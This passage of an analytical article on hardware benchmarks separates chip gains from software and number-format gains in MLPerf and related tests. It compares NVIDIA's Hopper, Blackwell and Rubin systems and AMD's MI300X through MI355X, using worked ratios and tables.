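When two systems have the same $N$ and need the same $n$, their times differ by the ratio of their delivered throughputs. MLPerf's closed division has rules to keep $n$ comparable. Submitters can use any framework, kernels and number format, but their model must be mathematically equivalent to MLCommons' reference code, and they can adjust only certain training settings. The open division allows other models and training methods.

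A test by the server maker HPE shows how much $n$ can matter. HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model, on a single GB300 rack in the open division. According to its statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, cut this to 158 minutes, and a smaller batch cut it to 50. HPE attributes the nearly tenfold speedup, which is larger than most generation ratios, to these settings alone.

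Timing starts when the system first touches the data, so it excludes startup and up to 20 minutes of compiling the model. Submitters repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the remaining noise at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging tests and ±5% for the others. Submitters publish their code. Results in the "available" category must use hardware that customers can buy or rent and software with a supported version number.

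MLPerf Inference fixes the model, the data and a minimum accuracy, and measures throughput. In its offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start. In its server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within set time limits.

### What two rounds can show

Comparing one chip's results across two rounds of the same test gives a same-chip gain. Comparing two chips in one round gives a generation ratio with each chip's current software, which is $T_{11}/T_{01}$ in the two-by-two table. If both chips appear in both rounds, their results fill all four cells. Comparing a new chip's latest result with an old chip's result from the previous round combines the effects of changes in chip and software, as many vendor comparisons do.

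The first two training rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, were six months apart and used the same generation of hardware. Mattson and colleagues found that the best results for 16 chips became 1.3 times as fast on average, even though MLCommons had raised several quality targets. Better software explains only part of this gain, because MLCommons had also changed some rules, for example by allowing an optimizer that suits large batches of images. Submitters also learned to use more chips at once, and the number of chips used for the fastest result on each test rose by an average factor of 5.5. A long-run chart of record times therefore reflects cluster size as well as chip speed.

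### The Llama 3.1 405B series

Training v5.0, in June 2025, included a test in which systems trained Llama 3.1 405B until its log perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell to 5.6. NVIDIA reports that this took 269.12 minutes on 512 Hopper GPUs and 121.09 minutes on 512 GPUs in GB200 systems, a ratio of 2.2. Both results come from the same round, so they compare the two generations with software of about the same date.

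NVIDIA also gives the GB200's throughput in this test as up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per GPU. If that applies to the 512-GPU run, the GB200 reached about 39% utilization in FP8. The ratio of 2.2 would then put the Hopper chips at about 880 TFLOP/s, or 45% utilization. Peak FP8 throughput rose by a factor of about 2.5 between the generations, so the newer chip delivered a smaller share of its peak.

In v5.1, five months later, NVIDIA trained every language model in the suite in NVFP4. Blackwell's Tensor Cores do twice as many operations per clock cycle in FP4 as in FP8, but a model trained in so few bits can miss the quality target. NVIDIA followed a published recipe for NVFP4 training and switched back to FP8 for the last few iterations, a step it calls "healing". The new format and other software improvements made the GB200 up to 1.4 times as fast as it had been in v5.0.

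The GB300 first appeared in the same round. NVIDIA reported that the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 did "last round", and 4.2 times as fast as Hopper. The GB200's result in v5.1 was 3.2 times as fast as Hopper's. The first two times in the table are official results, and the others are calculated from NVIDIA's rounded ratios.

| Round | System, 512 GPUs | Format | Minutes | Speed relative to Hopper |
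|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0 | Hopper | FP8 | 269 | 1 |
| v5.0 | GB200 | FP8 | 121 | 2.2 |
| v5.1 | GB200 | NVFP4 | about 84 | 3.2 |
| v5.1 | GB300 | NVFP4 | about 64 | 4.2 |

The same-round ratio of the GB300 to the GB200 is 4.2/3.2, or about 1.3. Allowing for rounding, it lies between 1.28 and 1.35. The advertised gain therefore splits into

$$\underbrace{1.9}_{\text{GB300 in v5.1 ÷ GB200 in v5.0}} \approx \underbrace{1.44}_{\text{GB200's software and format}} \times \underbrace{1.31}_{\text{newer chip}}$$

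On a logarithmic scale, software and the change of format account for 57% of the gain and the chip for 43% if the software is changed first. Calculating the split in the other order would require a result for a GB300 running the June 2025 software, and none exists. The chip's share would probably be smaller in that order, because the June 2025 software used FP8 and the GB300's peak is higher than the older chip's only in FP4. Much of the newer chip's advantage may therefore have depended on the new 4-bit recipe, which would make it an interaction between chip and software.

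The comparison with Hopper is also incomplete, because the factors of 3.2 and 4.2 both use Hopper's result from June. Hopper can't compute in NVFP4, but other improvements since then might have helped it. After v5.0, for instance, NVIDIA's engineers sped up fine-tuning of another model, Llama 2 70B, by 10% on Hopper and 8% on the GB200, according to NVIDIA's unverified tests. If Hopper had also gained 10% on Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300 would have been 3.8 times as fast instead of 4.2.

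It isn't clear how much of the 1.44 came from NVFP4 itself. The cloud company Lambda compared FP4 with FP8 on eight B200s, using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports an average speedup of 13% over ten trials, although its table seems to have the two times in the wrong columns. The format might help a larger model more, because matrix multiplication usually takes up more of its training time.

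NVIDIA also set a record of 10 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B in v5.1, 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell result in v5.0. This time the number of GPUs rose by a factor of 2.05, from 2,496 to 5,120, so speed per GPU rose by a factor of 1.3. NVIDIA reports a 42% gain per GPU at about the same cluster size, so the larger cluster lost some efficiency.

### Smaller gains on smaller models

Lambda made a similar comparison between rounds. Its GB300 rack fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in 1.26 minutes, 1.27 times as fast as the best GB200 rack in v5.0. Lambda attributed a factor of 1.12 to the chip and its larger memory and a factor of 1.13 to newer versions of the driver, CUDA, NCCL, cuBLAS and cuDNN, but it doesn't explain how it measured them.

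A comparison within a single round makes the 1.12 figure plausible. The cloud company Nebius submitted results for conventional eight-GPU servers with the B200 and the newer B300, the GPUs used in the GB200 and GB300. Nebius' *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that the B300 took 12.6% less time on average for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it 1.14 times as fast. The step from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra therefore made training roughly 1.1 times as fast on these models and 1.3 times as fast on Llama 3.1 405B, while the most prominent figure was 1.9.

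### All four cells for DeepSeek-R1

MLPerf Inference had results for both chips in two consecutive rounds, v5.1 in September 2025 and v6.0 in April 2026. The next table gives the offline throughput of a 72-GPU rack on DeepSeek-R1, in thousands of tokens per second. The v5.1 figures come from Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* and the v6.0 figures from NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of official results in Chinese. The GB300's v6.0 figure is the combined throughput of four racks divided by four.

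| | v5.1 | v6.0 | Same-chip gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 290 | 486 | 1.68 |
| GB300 | 421 | 624 | 1.48 |
| GB300 ÷ GB200 | 1.45 | 1.28 | |

Throughput rose by a factor of 2.15 from the GB200 in v5.1 to the GB300 in v6.0. The chip's share of this gain is 49% if the chip changes first and 33% if the software does. The interaction between chip and software is a factor of 0.88, which is negative on a logarithmic scale. The newer chip's lead appears to shrink because the older chip gained more from the new software. In NVIDIA's training tests on DeepSeek-V3, the interaction was a factor of 1.18, and the newer chip's lead grew.

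That may only reflect the use of four racks for the GB300's later figure, because spreading work over several racks can reduce speed. If this slowed the GB300 by about 12%, a single rack would have kept the GB300's lead of 1.45, and there would be no interaction.

The server scenario suggests that the loss can be large. NVIDIA reported that one GB300 rack ran DeepSeek-R1 in this scenario 2.7 times as fast as six months earlier, its largest reported gain on unchanged hardware in Inference v6.0. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* lists 1.56 million tokens per second for four racks. That is 390,000 per rack, only 1.86 times Wccftech's figure for one rack in v5.1. The loss may be smaller for offline requests, which have no set time limits for answers, but the table can't show that the GB300's lead really shrank.

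### The software changes in Training v6.0

In June 2026 MLCommons added DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to the training suite. Both are mixture-of-experts models. MLCommons (2026) explains that nearly all major new generative models of the previous two years had used this kind of sparse computation. NVIDIA had to improve several parts of the software for the new tests, and it published the gain from most of the changes. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 are below.

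| Change | Speedup of the whole run |
|---|---|
| Running each training step without the CPU, plus fused kernels | more than 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Exchanging tokens between GPUs during computation | 8% |
| Dividing the model more evenly among GPUs | 4% |

The CPU normally launches each GPU kernel. NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs feature avoids this by recording a long sequence of kernels that the GPU can replay on its own. This was difficult for mixture-of-experts models because the number of tokens each expert will receive isn't known in advance, and the CPU had to wait for that number before launching the next kernels. NVIDIA's engineers wrote kernels that read the number from GPU memory, which let them record a complete training step. On gpt-oss-20b, the recording and fused kernels sped up training by 93%, presumably because a small model's kernels finish so quickly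 that waiting for the CPU takes up much of the time.

The four gains multiply to 1.27. In NVIDIA's own tests of DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, throughput rose by the same factor over three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s. The four gains therefore account for the whole increase, yet NVIDIA also credits the 8-bit attention recipe with a speedup that it doesn't quantify separately. The percentages probably overlap or have different baselines, so they don't provide an exact breakdown.

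Some of the changes, such as dividing a model evenly among GPUs, would also help older chips. The benefit of others depends partly on the chip. The engineers made the kernels that choose experts five times as fast, mostly by fusing them and replacing 64-bit arithmetic with 32-bit. The speedup would probably be smaller on an H100 because it has more 64-bit hardware than Blackwell Ultra.

The Llama 3.1 8B benchmark was already in v5.1, so the official results show a gain on the same chip. Lambda told MLCommons that its rack of 72 GB300s took 14.25 minutes to complete the benchmark in November 2025 and 11.59 minutes the following June. The rack was therefore 1.23 times as fast after about seven months.

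### Rubin's first results

Rubin first appeared in Inference v6.1, in September 2026, as a preview system. electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), a Russian report, cites NVIDIA's figures of up to 2.5 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 and up to 3.7 times on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. It also cites MLCommons, which says the best DeepSeek-R1 server result per chip had risen by a factor of 5.7 in a year and attributes the rise to new chips, lower precision and better software together. The GB300's server result had risen by a factor of 2.7 by April, which leaves a factor of about 2.1 for Rubin and any later software, or 43% of the year's gain on a logarithmic scale.

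Training v6.1 followed on November 16. NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with GB300 systems from the same round, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one that produced the 1.9 figure a year earlier.

| Test | GPUs | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 |
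| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 |

On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin took 4.14 minutes and the GB300 took 8.03. CoreWeave compared its own Rubin and older GB200 entries from the same round and found Rubin 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.9 times as fast on Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing these ratios by Rubin's lead over the GB300 would make the GB300 1.4 times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.2 times as fast on Llama. These figures roughly match the other same-round results, although the tests come from different companies and the DeepSeek-V3 runs used different numbers of GPUs.

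NVIDIA considers Rubin's software "already highly mature". It reran three of the tests (Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and DLRMv4) with newer software and got faster times, which MLCommons hasn't verified. The GB300 had been in MLPerf Training for a year by then, so its software was probably past its fastest period of improvement. Rubin's lead will therefore likely grow on at least some models.

Software updates were still improving performance on older hardware in this round. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report, puts NVIDIA's gains from software at 20% to 85%, depending on the model, and AMD's at about 20% on unchanged hardware. It attributes part of the progress to coding agents, which now help engineers tune kernels. If that continues, same-chip gains might come faster than in earlier generations.

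### InferenceX and MLPerf Endpoints

New software can change a lot in the six months between benchmark rounds. SemiAnalysis' InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that began in October 2025, instead reruns automated tests on real GPUs as the software for serving language models changes. The tests originally ran every night.

InferenceX tests each combination of chip, language model, number format and serving program by sending requests with set input and output lengths. It varies how many requests run at once and how many GPUs share a copy of the model. Each setting gives one point, made up of the speed each user gets and the throughput per GPU. The best points form the curve $T(v)$ from the comparison of Hopper and Blackwell above. Each result has a date, so a reader can follow one chip through several software versions or compare two chips in the same week.

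Repeated benchmarks fill in more of the two-by-two table than a single launch announcement does, but they don't ensure equal effort on both chips. An automated test can install a new software version by itself, but someone has to write the settings for a new technique, such as another way of dividing the model among GPUs. Vendors' engineers do much of that work, which may be one reason the H200's curve stayed flat while the GB200's rose.

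MLCommons now has a benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, that also measures throughput at different response speeds. It tests coding agents and other multistep work. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin had more than 10 times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a large open model, when each user received at least 50 tokens per second. The Rubin result is provisional. The 32 Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once, while the 48 GB300 chips handled 48, or one each, so the older system was again close to its limit. In training, where nobody waits for individual answers, Rubin outperformed the GB300 by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

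### Missing results and retired tests

Companies choose which tests to enter and can leave out those on which a chip does badly. In Training v6.0, only NVIDIA's platform had results for all seven tests. Mattson and colleagues give such omissions as one reason for not combining the tests into a single score. Another is that no set of weights would suit every user. Energy results are especially rare. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that only Lenovo submitted a power measurement in v5.0, so nobody could compare training performance per watt across companies.

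Older chips also disappear from the results or get less attention. NVIDIA announced in June 2026 that the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* presents this as a result "in this round", but two of the entries listed under the chart in NVIDIA's technical post are from v5.1, including the GB200 system from the Llama 3.1 405B series. At least one bar therefore seems to compare a GB300 running new software with a GB200 running software from November 2025.

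Even results from the same round can come from software of different ages. For v6.0, KRAI fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on Hopper chips using code based on NVIDIA's from v5.0, a year earlier. Nebius resubmitted its v5.0 results for Llama 3.1 405B in v5.1. Companies may choose different programs for similar chips. In NVIDIA's table for Inference v6.0, eight B200s from Dell slightly outperformed eight B300s from Nebius on Qwen3-VL. Dell's entry used vLLM, while Nebius's listed NVIDIA's TensorRT. When both generations ran TensorRT on four chips in NVIDIA's own racks, the newer one was 1.4 times as fast.

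The tests don't last long. Of the seven in Training v5.0, three remained a year later, and only the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B remained in November 2026. In Inference v6.0, MLCommons (2026) replaced or updated five of the eleven data-center tests and added a test for edge devices. It has good reasons for this. For example, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) explains that image generators had grown roughly tenfold and changed their architecture since MLCommons chose Stable Diffusion v2 in 2023. A benchmark that kept the old model would measure work that few people still do.

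Replacing benchmark models cuts long series of results short. Llama 3.1 405B was in only three rounds, all before Rubin's debut. To compare Rubin with Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B, an analyst would have to chain together ratios from different models, which may not hold for that one. Software can also be poorly tuned for a new test at first. The 93% gain on gpt-oss-20b came as engineers prepared for the model's first round, and similar gains are less likely once a model has been in the suite for years.

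### Whether users get the same speed

Vendors have strong reasons to tune their software for MLPerf, and some of that work is specific to the test. For its 2,496-GPU run of Llama 3.1 405B in v5.0, NVIDIA divided the model and the data so that most communication stayed inside each rack. A laboratory with a different model or cluster size would have to find its own best division.

Many of the improvements do reach users. NVIDIA released its faster attention kernels through cuDNN and planned to include the changes it made after v5.0 in its NeMo framework. CoreWeave, a well-equipped cloud company, used a public NeMo release to run Llama 3.1 405B on 4,096 GB300s in v6.0, and says customers can run the same software without manual configuration. On DeepSeek-V3 with 256 Rubin chips, CoreWeave took 17.65 minutes, about 10% longer than NVIDIA's time of about 16 minutes.

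KRAI had more trouble on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. NVIDIA's code relied on container tools that the machine doesn't support, so KRAI had to rewrite that part before it could start optimizing. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips then took 30% to 35% longer than the same number of H200s. Both chips belong to the Hopper generation, and KRAI attributes most of the difference to power, since the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700.

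The short runs are another reason for caution. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to its target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, while developers train large models for weeks or months. Over that time, hardware failures and restarts reduce throughput, and rounding errors from a 4-bit format have longer to build up. Failures are still a problem, but some evidence suggests that 4-bit training works at full length. NVIDIA says it used the 4-bit format NVFP4 to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters.

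Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American research center, uses the Llama 3.1 405B test with rules for measuring untuned speed. Its *Benchmark Overview* defines a baseline run as "out-of-the-box" performance. For this run, vendors can change compiler options, substitute libraries and divide the work differently, but they can't edit the code unless it fails to run on their machine. Comparing a baseline run with a fully tuned MLPerf run on the same chips would show how much of the published speed depends on work that most users can't do themselves.

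## Tests with other vendors' chips and independent software

In the second half of 2024, SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI300X, a data-center GPU, against NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The MI300X was the fastest of the three according to its published specifications. SemiAnalysis ran it with the public release of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and with builds tuned by AMD's engineers. The test shows how chips with similar specifications perform with different software, and how much the tuned builds improved the MI300X's performance.

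### The MI300X against the H100 and H200

In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) began by timing matrix multiplications, mostly in shapes that Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The MI300X ran a software build that one of AMD's principal engineers had put together by hand. Throughput is in TFLOP/s.

| | MI300X | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
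| Memory (GB) | 192 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 5.3 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| BF16 peak | 1,307 | 989 | 989 |
| BF16 delivered | 620 | 720 | 720 |
| BF16 utilization | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| FP8 delivered | 990 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

In BF16, the MI300X delivered 0.86 times the H100's throughput, which splits into two factors:

$$\underbrace{0.86}_{\text{delivered}} \approx \underbrace{1.32}_{\text{peak}} \times \underbrace{0.65}_{\text{utilization}}$$

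At 55% utilization, the MI300X would have matched the H100.

Patel and colleagues blamed AMD's software, in which they had found many problems. For a couple of months in 2024, one of PyTorch's two common functions for multiplying matrices called a library optimized for the MI300X, while the other, which most models use, called a much slower one. The attention kernel that AMD's documentation recommended ran at under 20 TFLOP/s that summer, less than 2% of the chip's peak. AMD had fixed another attention bug internally in May, but the fix didn't reach any public version until October. AMD's libraries also chose the wrong algorithm for most matrix shapes, so users had to run a tuning tool for an hour or two, and again after any small change to their code.

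The training tests used ordinary PyTorch code on one eight-GPU server. In BF16, the MI300X was slower than both NVIDIA chips on all four models, whether it ran AMD's public release, a nightly build or the hand-made build from November. AMD then asked for more time and sent a development build dated December 21. With that build, the MI300X beat both NVIDIA chips on Llama 3 8B and on a four-layer version of Llama 3 70B. It was still slower on a small GPT model and slightly slower than the H100 on Mistral 7B, which uses a less common form of attention.

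The MI300X chip was the same in all these runs, so software alone had put it behind on the two Llama models. The runs are much better evidence of the software's effect than the low utilization is. They don't show that the MI300X would win if both companies' software had received equal effort, though. NVIDIA's chips ran a standard public release, while AMD's engineers had spent months fixing problems that the testers reported. The MI300X also ran with a larger batch, and the benchmark didn't count the extra training a large batch can require.

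### Power, memory and networking

Power limits, as well as software, could cause low utilization. The MI300X's peak throughput assumes the peak clock speed AMD specifies, 2,100 MHz, but under heavy load a chip may have to slow down to stay within its power limit. AMD's *Posts by Ben Sander* describes how both software efficiency and clock frequency affect the highest throughput a chip can sustain. If the MI300X had averaged about 1,370 MHz in the BF16 test, its arithmetic units would have been as busy as those of an H100 running at full clock speed, and software would explain none of the gap in utilization. The H100 also slows down under load, so the real effect is smaller, but calculating it would require both chips' clock speeds during the test.

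There is some evidence that power affected the results. Patel and colleagues note that the numbers in the matrices affect the measured speed, and they used normally distributed random values to resemble those in a real model. A kernel performs the same operations whatever the numbers are, so the speed probably varies because some numbers make more transistors switch, which uses more power and forces the chip to lower its clock speed.

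The MI300X had more memory and more bandwidth than the H100 or H200, so memory can't explain its deficit. Memory does affect training speed, though. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic units, ran the same software and tied on matrix multiplication, but the H200, which has more memory and bandwidth, was faster in FP8 training. A cross-vendor training test therefore includes a memory effect, which here should have favored AMD.

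Networking is harder to separate from software. Inside a server, each MI300X has a total of 448 GB/s of bandwidth to the other seven chips, nearly the same as the H100's 450. But AMD's links connect the chips in pairs, so two chips can exchange data at only 64 GB/s. NVIDIA's switches let any two chips use the full 450, and can also add up numbers as they pass through. When the testers joined two servers, the H100 led by 10% to 25%. With 32 GPUs on Ethernet, AMD's chips took about twice as long as H100s on InfiniBand to combine their results, a step that training repeats constantly.

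NVIDIA's own version of Ethernet came close to InfiniBand, so Ethernet alone doesn't explain AMD's slower results. Patel and colleagues credit NVIDIA's performance to developing its network together with its NCCL library. AMD's equivalent library is a modified copy of NCCL, and the team behind it had regular access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while NVIDIA's team could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. The slow links and the weaker library both held AMD back, but these tests don't separate their effects.

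A chip's design can also make it hard to write fast software for. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) say in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that engineers who write kernels for AMD's chips have long struggled with the chips' several layers of cache. AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, has a simpler cache arrangement, closer to NVIDIA's. A kernel may therefore be slow on the MI300X partly because of the hardware's design, even if a better kernel would fix the problem.

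If one chip is slower than another with similar specifications, that isn't enough to show that software is the cause. Running better software on the slower chip is a more direct test, and AMD's chips later provided many such before-and-after results.

### AMD's position in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX*, first released in October 2025, reported that faults in ROCm were far less frequent than at the end of 2024. AMD also submitted its first MLPerf Training results in June 2025. The table gives AMD's speed as a share of NVIDIA's in three MLPerf rounds.

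| Round | Chips | Tests | AMD ÷ NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference v5.1, September 2025 | MI325X and H200 | Llama 2 70B, Mixtral, image generation | 0.88 to 1.11 |
| Inference v6.0, April 2026 | MI355X and B300 | Llama 2 70B | 0.92 to 1.04 |
| Training v6.0, June 2026 | MI355X and B200 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.95 |

The first row comes from AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* (2025), which compares AMD's own entries with the average of entries from NVIDIA's partners, so NVIDIA's best result may have been higher. The MI325X has the same peak throughput as the MI300X but more memory. Its peak throughput was therefore about 1.3 times the H200's, but the two chips roughly tied in practice. The MI325X is also a 1,000-watt chip, according to figures in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*. The H200s in KRAI's comparison drew about 700 watts, so a buyer short of electricity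 would still have had good reason to prefer the H200.

For the second row, StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* adds that the MI355X matched the B200 when all requests were available from the start. In the third row, AMD (2026) puts the MI355X within 5% of the B200 on fine-tuning and within 6% on Llama 3.1 8B. Ten other companies submitted training results on AMD's chips that were within 6% of AMD's on both tests, so the speed didn't depend on one specially prepared machine.

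AMD's utilization in these tests must be close to NVIDIA's, because the MI355X and the B200 have roughly the same peak speed in 4-bit formats. This is a big change from 2024, when the MI300X's utilization was about two-thirds of the H100's. But AMD has changed both its chips and its software since then, and both training tests ran on a single server, where the network between servers doesn't matter. AMD entered three of the seven training tests, none of which used a large mixture-of-experts model.

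### What newer ROCm versions added

Gains on unchanged AMD chips isolate the effect of software more clearly. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports these improvements over the roughly seven months from Training v5.1 to v6.0.

| | MI355X | MI350X |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 19% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 11% |

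If the 19% is a reduction in minutes, the chip became 1.23 times as fast. These figures also include the effect of AMD's move from FP8 to MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share a scale. The hardware supported MXFP4 from the start, but AMD had to work out the training recipe. Llama 2 70B didn't reach the quality target in MXFP4 alone, so AMD's engineers switched to FP8 for the last part of the run, an approach they either copied from NVIDIA or arrived at themselves. Arunachalam and colleagues don't give a result with the new kernels and the old format, which would show what the kernels added.

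AMD's engineers made FLUX.1, an image generator, train 28% faster by replacing a single kernel. PyTorch's Triton compiler had generated the original, and the engineers wrote the replacement themselves. The kernel handles normalization, a simple step that rescales numbers between layers.

AMD also reports that its speed on Llama 2 70B rose 3.5-fold from the MI300X in June 2025 to the MI355X in June 2026, and attributes the gain to the chip, the software and the 4-bit format together. The increase in peak speed on the datasheets could account for the whole gain, since the MI300X's 8-bit peak is about 2.6 petaflops and the MI355X's 4-bit peak is up to 10, a ratio of 3.8. The gain still depended on software, because without a 4-bit recipe the MI355X would have been limited to its 8-bit peak, which is about half as high.

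Inference gains were less steady. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues found that AMD had nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's FP4 throughput at the same response speed in under two months. Shan and colleagues later reported that fixes to vLLM and AMD's kernel library had made Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, up to 18 times as fast for each user in less than 30 days. In the worst case, then, the earlier software had reached less than 6% of the speed the chip could provide. A comparison with NVIDIA just before the fixes would have been almost useless for judging AMD's hardware.

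### Features that work alone but not together

AMD's remaining problem in early 2026 was combining optimizations. Large services often run the two stages of answering a request on separate GPUs. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer token by token, and most of the time goes to fetching data from memory. Services also spread a model's experts over many GPUs and use FP4.

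Patel and colleagues tested AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 with SGLang, an open-source program for running language models that works on both. The chips performed about equally in FP8 with the two stages on separate GPUs, but the MI355X fell well behind when it also used FP4. The B200 pulled further ahead when it ran NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM instead of SGLang.

Some of this evidence comes from AMD's MI355X rather than an NVIDIA chip. Calculations by both SemiAnalysis and AMD indicated that the MI355X should be faster with the stages separated than on a single server, but at higher response speeds the separated setup was slower. Both setups used the same chip, so its peak throughput can't explain the result. Patel and colleagues attributed it to unoptimized kernels and communication routines.

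By July, Shan and colleagues had a much better opinion of AMD's software. AMD had published its first recipe for separated serving in January, many months after NVIDIA. For MiniMax M3, a newer model, AMD had a recipe ready on the day of release, and its speed had caught up with the B200's. They still found combinations that crashed or gave wrong answers. Until March 2026, one setup for DeepSeek-R1 scored near zero on a test of school mathematics, while a similar setup scored above 95%. A benchmark that only counted tokens would not have detected this failure.

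In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), AMD argues that published comparisons are unfair to it for other reasons. It objects to NVIDIA's use of InferenceX data to claim the fiftyfold gain over Hopper, and says the MI355X often matches a GB300 rack in the same operating mode. That is plausible for FP8 on one server, but SemiAnalysis' results from the month before contradict it for FP4 spread over many GPUs. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) had already found in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* that the result differed from task to task.

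### SGLang on the GB200

If NVIDIA tunes its own software mainly for the newest chip, a program from outside the company might give a more neutral comparison of generations. One such program is SGLang, developed by a community around the research organization LMSYS. In June 2025 LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reported that SGLang generated 7,583 tokens per second per GPU on a GB200 rack, 2.7 times its speed on H100s. In September LMSYS published a second part, with results from faster kernels and smaller number formats. The next table gives tokens per second per GPU for prompts of 2,000 tokens. The H100 figures are calculated from the published ratios.

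| | Attention and experts | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, earlier test | Older formats | about 6,900 | about 2,800 |
| GB200, June 2025 | Older formats | | 7,583 |
| GB200, September 2025 | BF16 and FP8 | 18,471 | 9,087 |
| GB200, September 2025 | FP8 and NVFP4 | 26,156 | 13,386 |

LMSYS advertises the last row, as a speedup of 3.8 times for prefill and 4.8 times for decode. The decode figure splits into three steps:

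$$\underbrace{4.8}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{2.7}_{\text{GB200 in June}} \times \underbrace{1.20}_{\text{three months of software}} \times \underbrace{1.47}_{\text{smaller formats}}$$

The formats account for 25% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For prefill, they contribute a factor of 1.42, or 26%. Without them, the GB200 was 2.7 times as fast as the H100 at prefill and 3.3 times as fast at decode.

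The quarter is an estimate, because more than the formats changed between the last two rows. LMSYS warns that the two versions use different supporting kernels, some not yet fully optimized, and differ in how well tokens were spread among the experts. The prefill runs also divided the model among four GPUs in one case and two in the other. Tests of individual kernels isolate the effect of the formats better. In those tests, the smaller formats made attention 1.8 times as fast and matrix multiplication up to 1.9 times as fast. The whole system gained less, as Amdahl's law would predict. But smaller numbers also leave room in memory for more simultaneous requests, a benefit that kernel tests don't measure. In LMSYS' tests, cutting the batch from 1,408 requests to 768 lowered throughput by about a tenth.

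The 1.47 may not all be due to Blackwell either, because the H100 might also have gained from 8-bit attention. LMSYS didn't test this, and used H100 figures from an earlier post in both parts. The September comparison therefore has the familiar flaw of comparing new software on the new chip with old software on the old one. If three more months of work had sped up the H100 by the same factor of 1.20, the 4.8 would fall to about 4.0.

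The June figure of 2.7 is closer to a comparison at one date, but it reflects the rack as well as the chip. LMSYS attributes it to higher memory bandwidth and arithmetic throughput, larger memory, and the NVLink connection between all the GPUs. On H100s, SGLang had to split each batch in two so that one half could compute while the other sent data over the slower network. On the GB200 it didn't need to, and the kernels ran more efficiently on whole batches.

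SGLang also depends partly on the chip vendors. It decides which requests to process together and where to send them, but calls kernels from other libraries for the heavy arithmetic. Several of those came from NVIDIA or had its engineers' help. In the June post, LMSYS thanks 21 NVIDIA employees by name for work that included Blackwell versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP, two libraries that DeepSeek had written for Hopper. The September version took its main attention kernel for decoding from TensorRT-LLM. Results from running an outside program on two chip generations therefore still reflect how much software work the vendor put into each. The same is true of the tests of AMD against NVIDIA, in which SGLang calls AMD's kernels on one chip and NVIDIA's on the other.

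### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems that write kernels could weaken the link between vendor software and new chips more than independent software does. If they made tuning much less work, engineers could tune code for an old chip, or a rival's chip, as thoroughly as NVIDIA does for its newest one.

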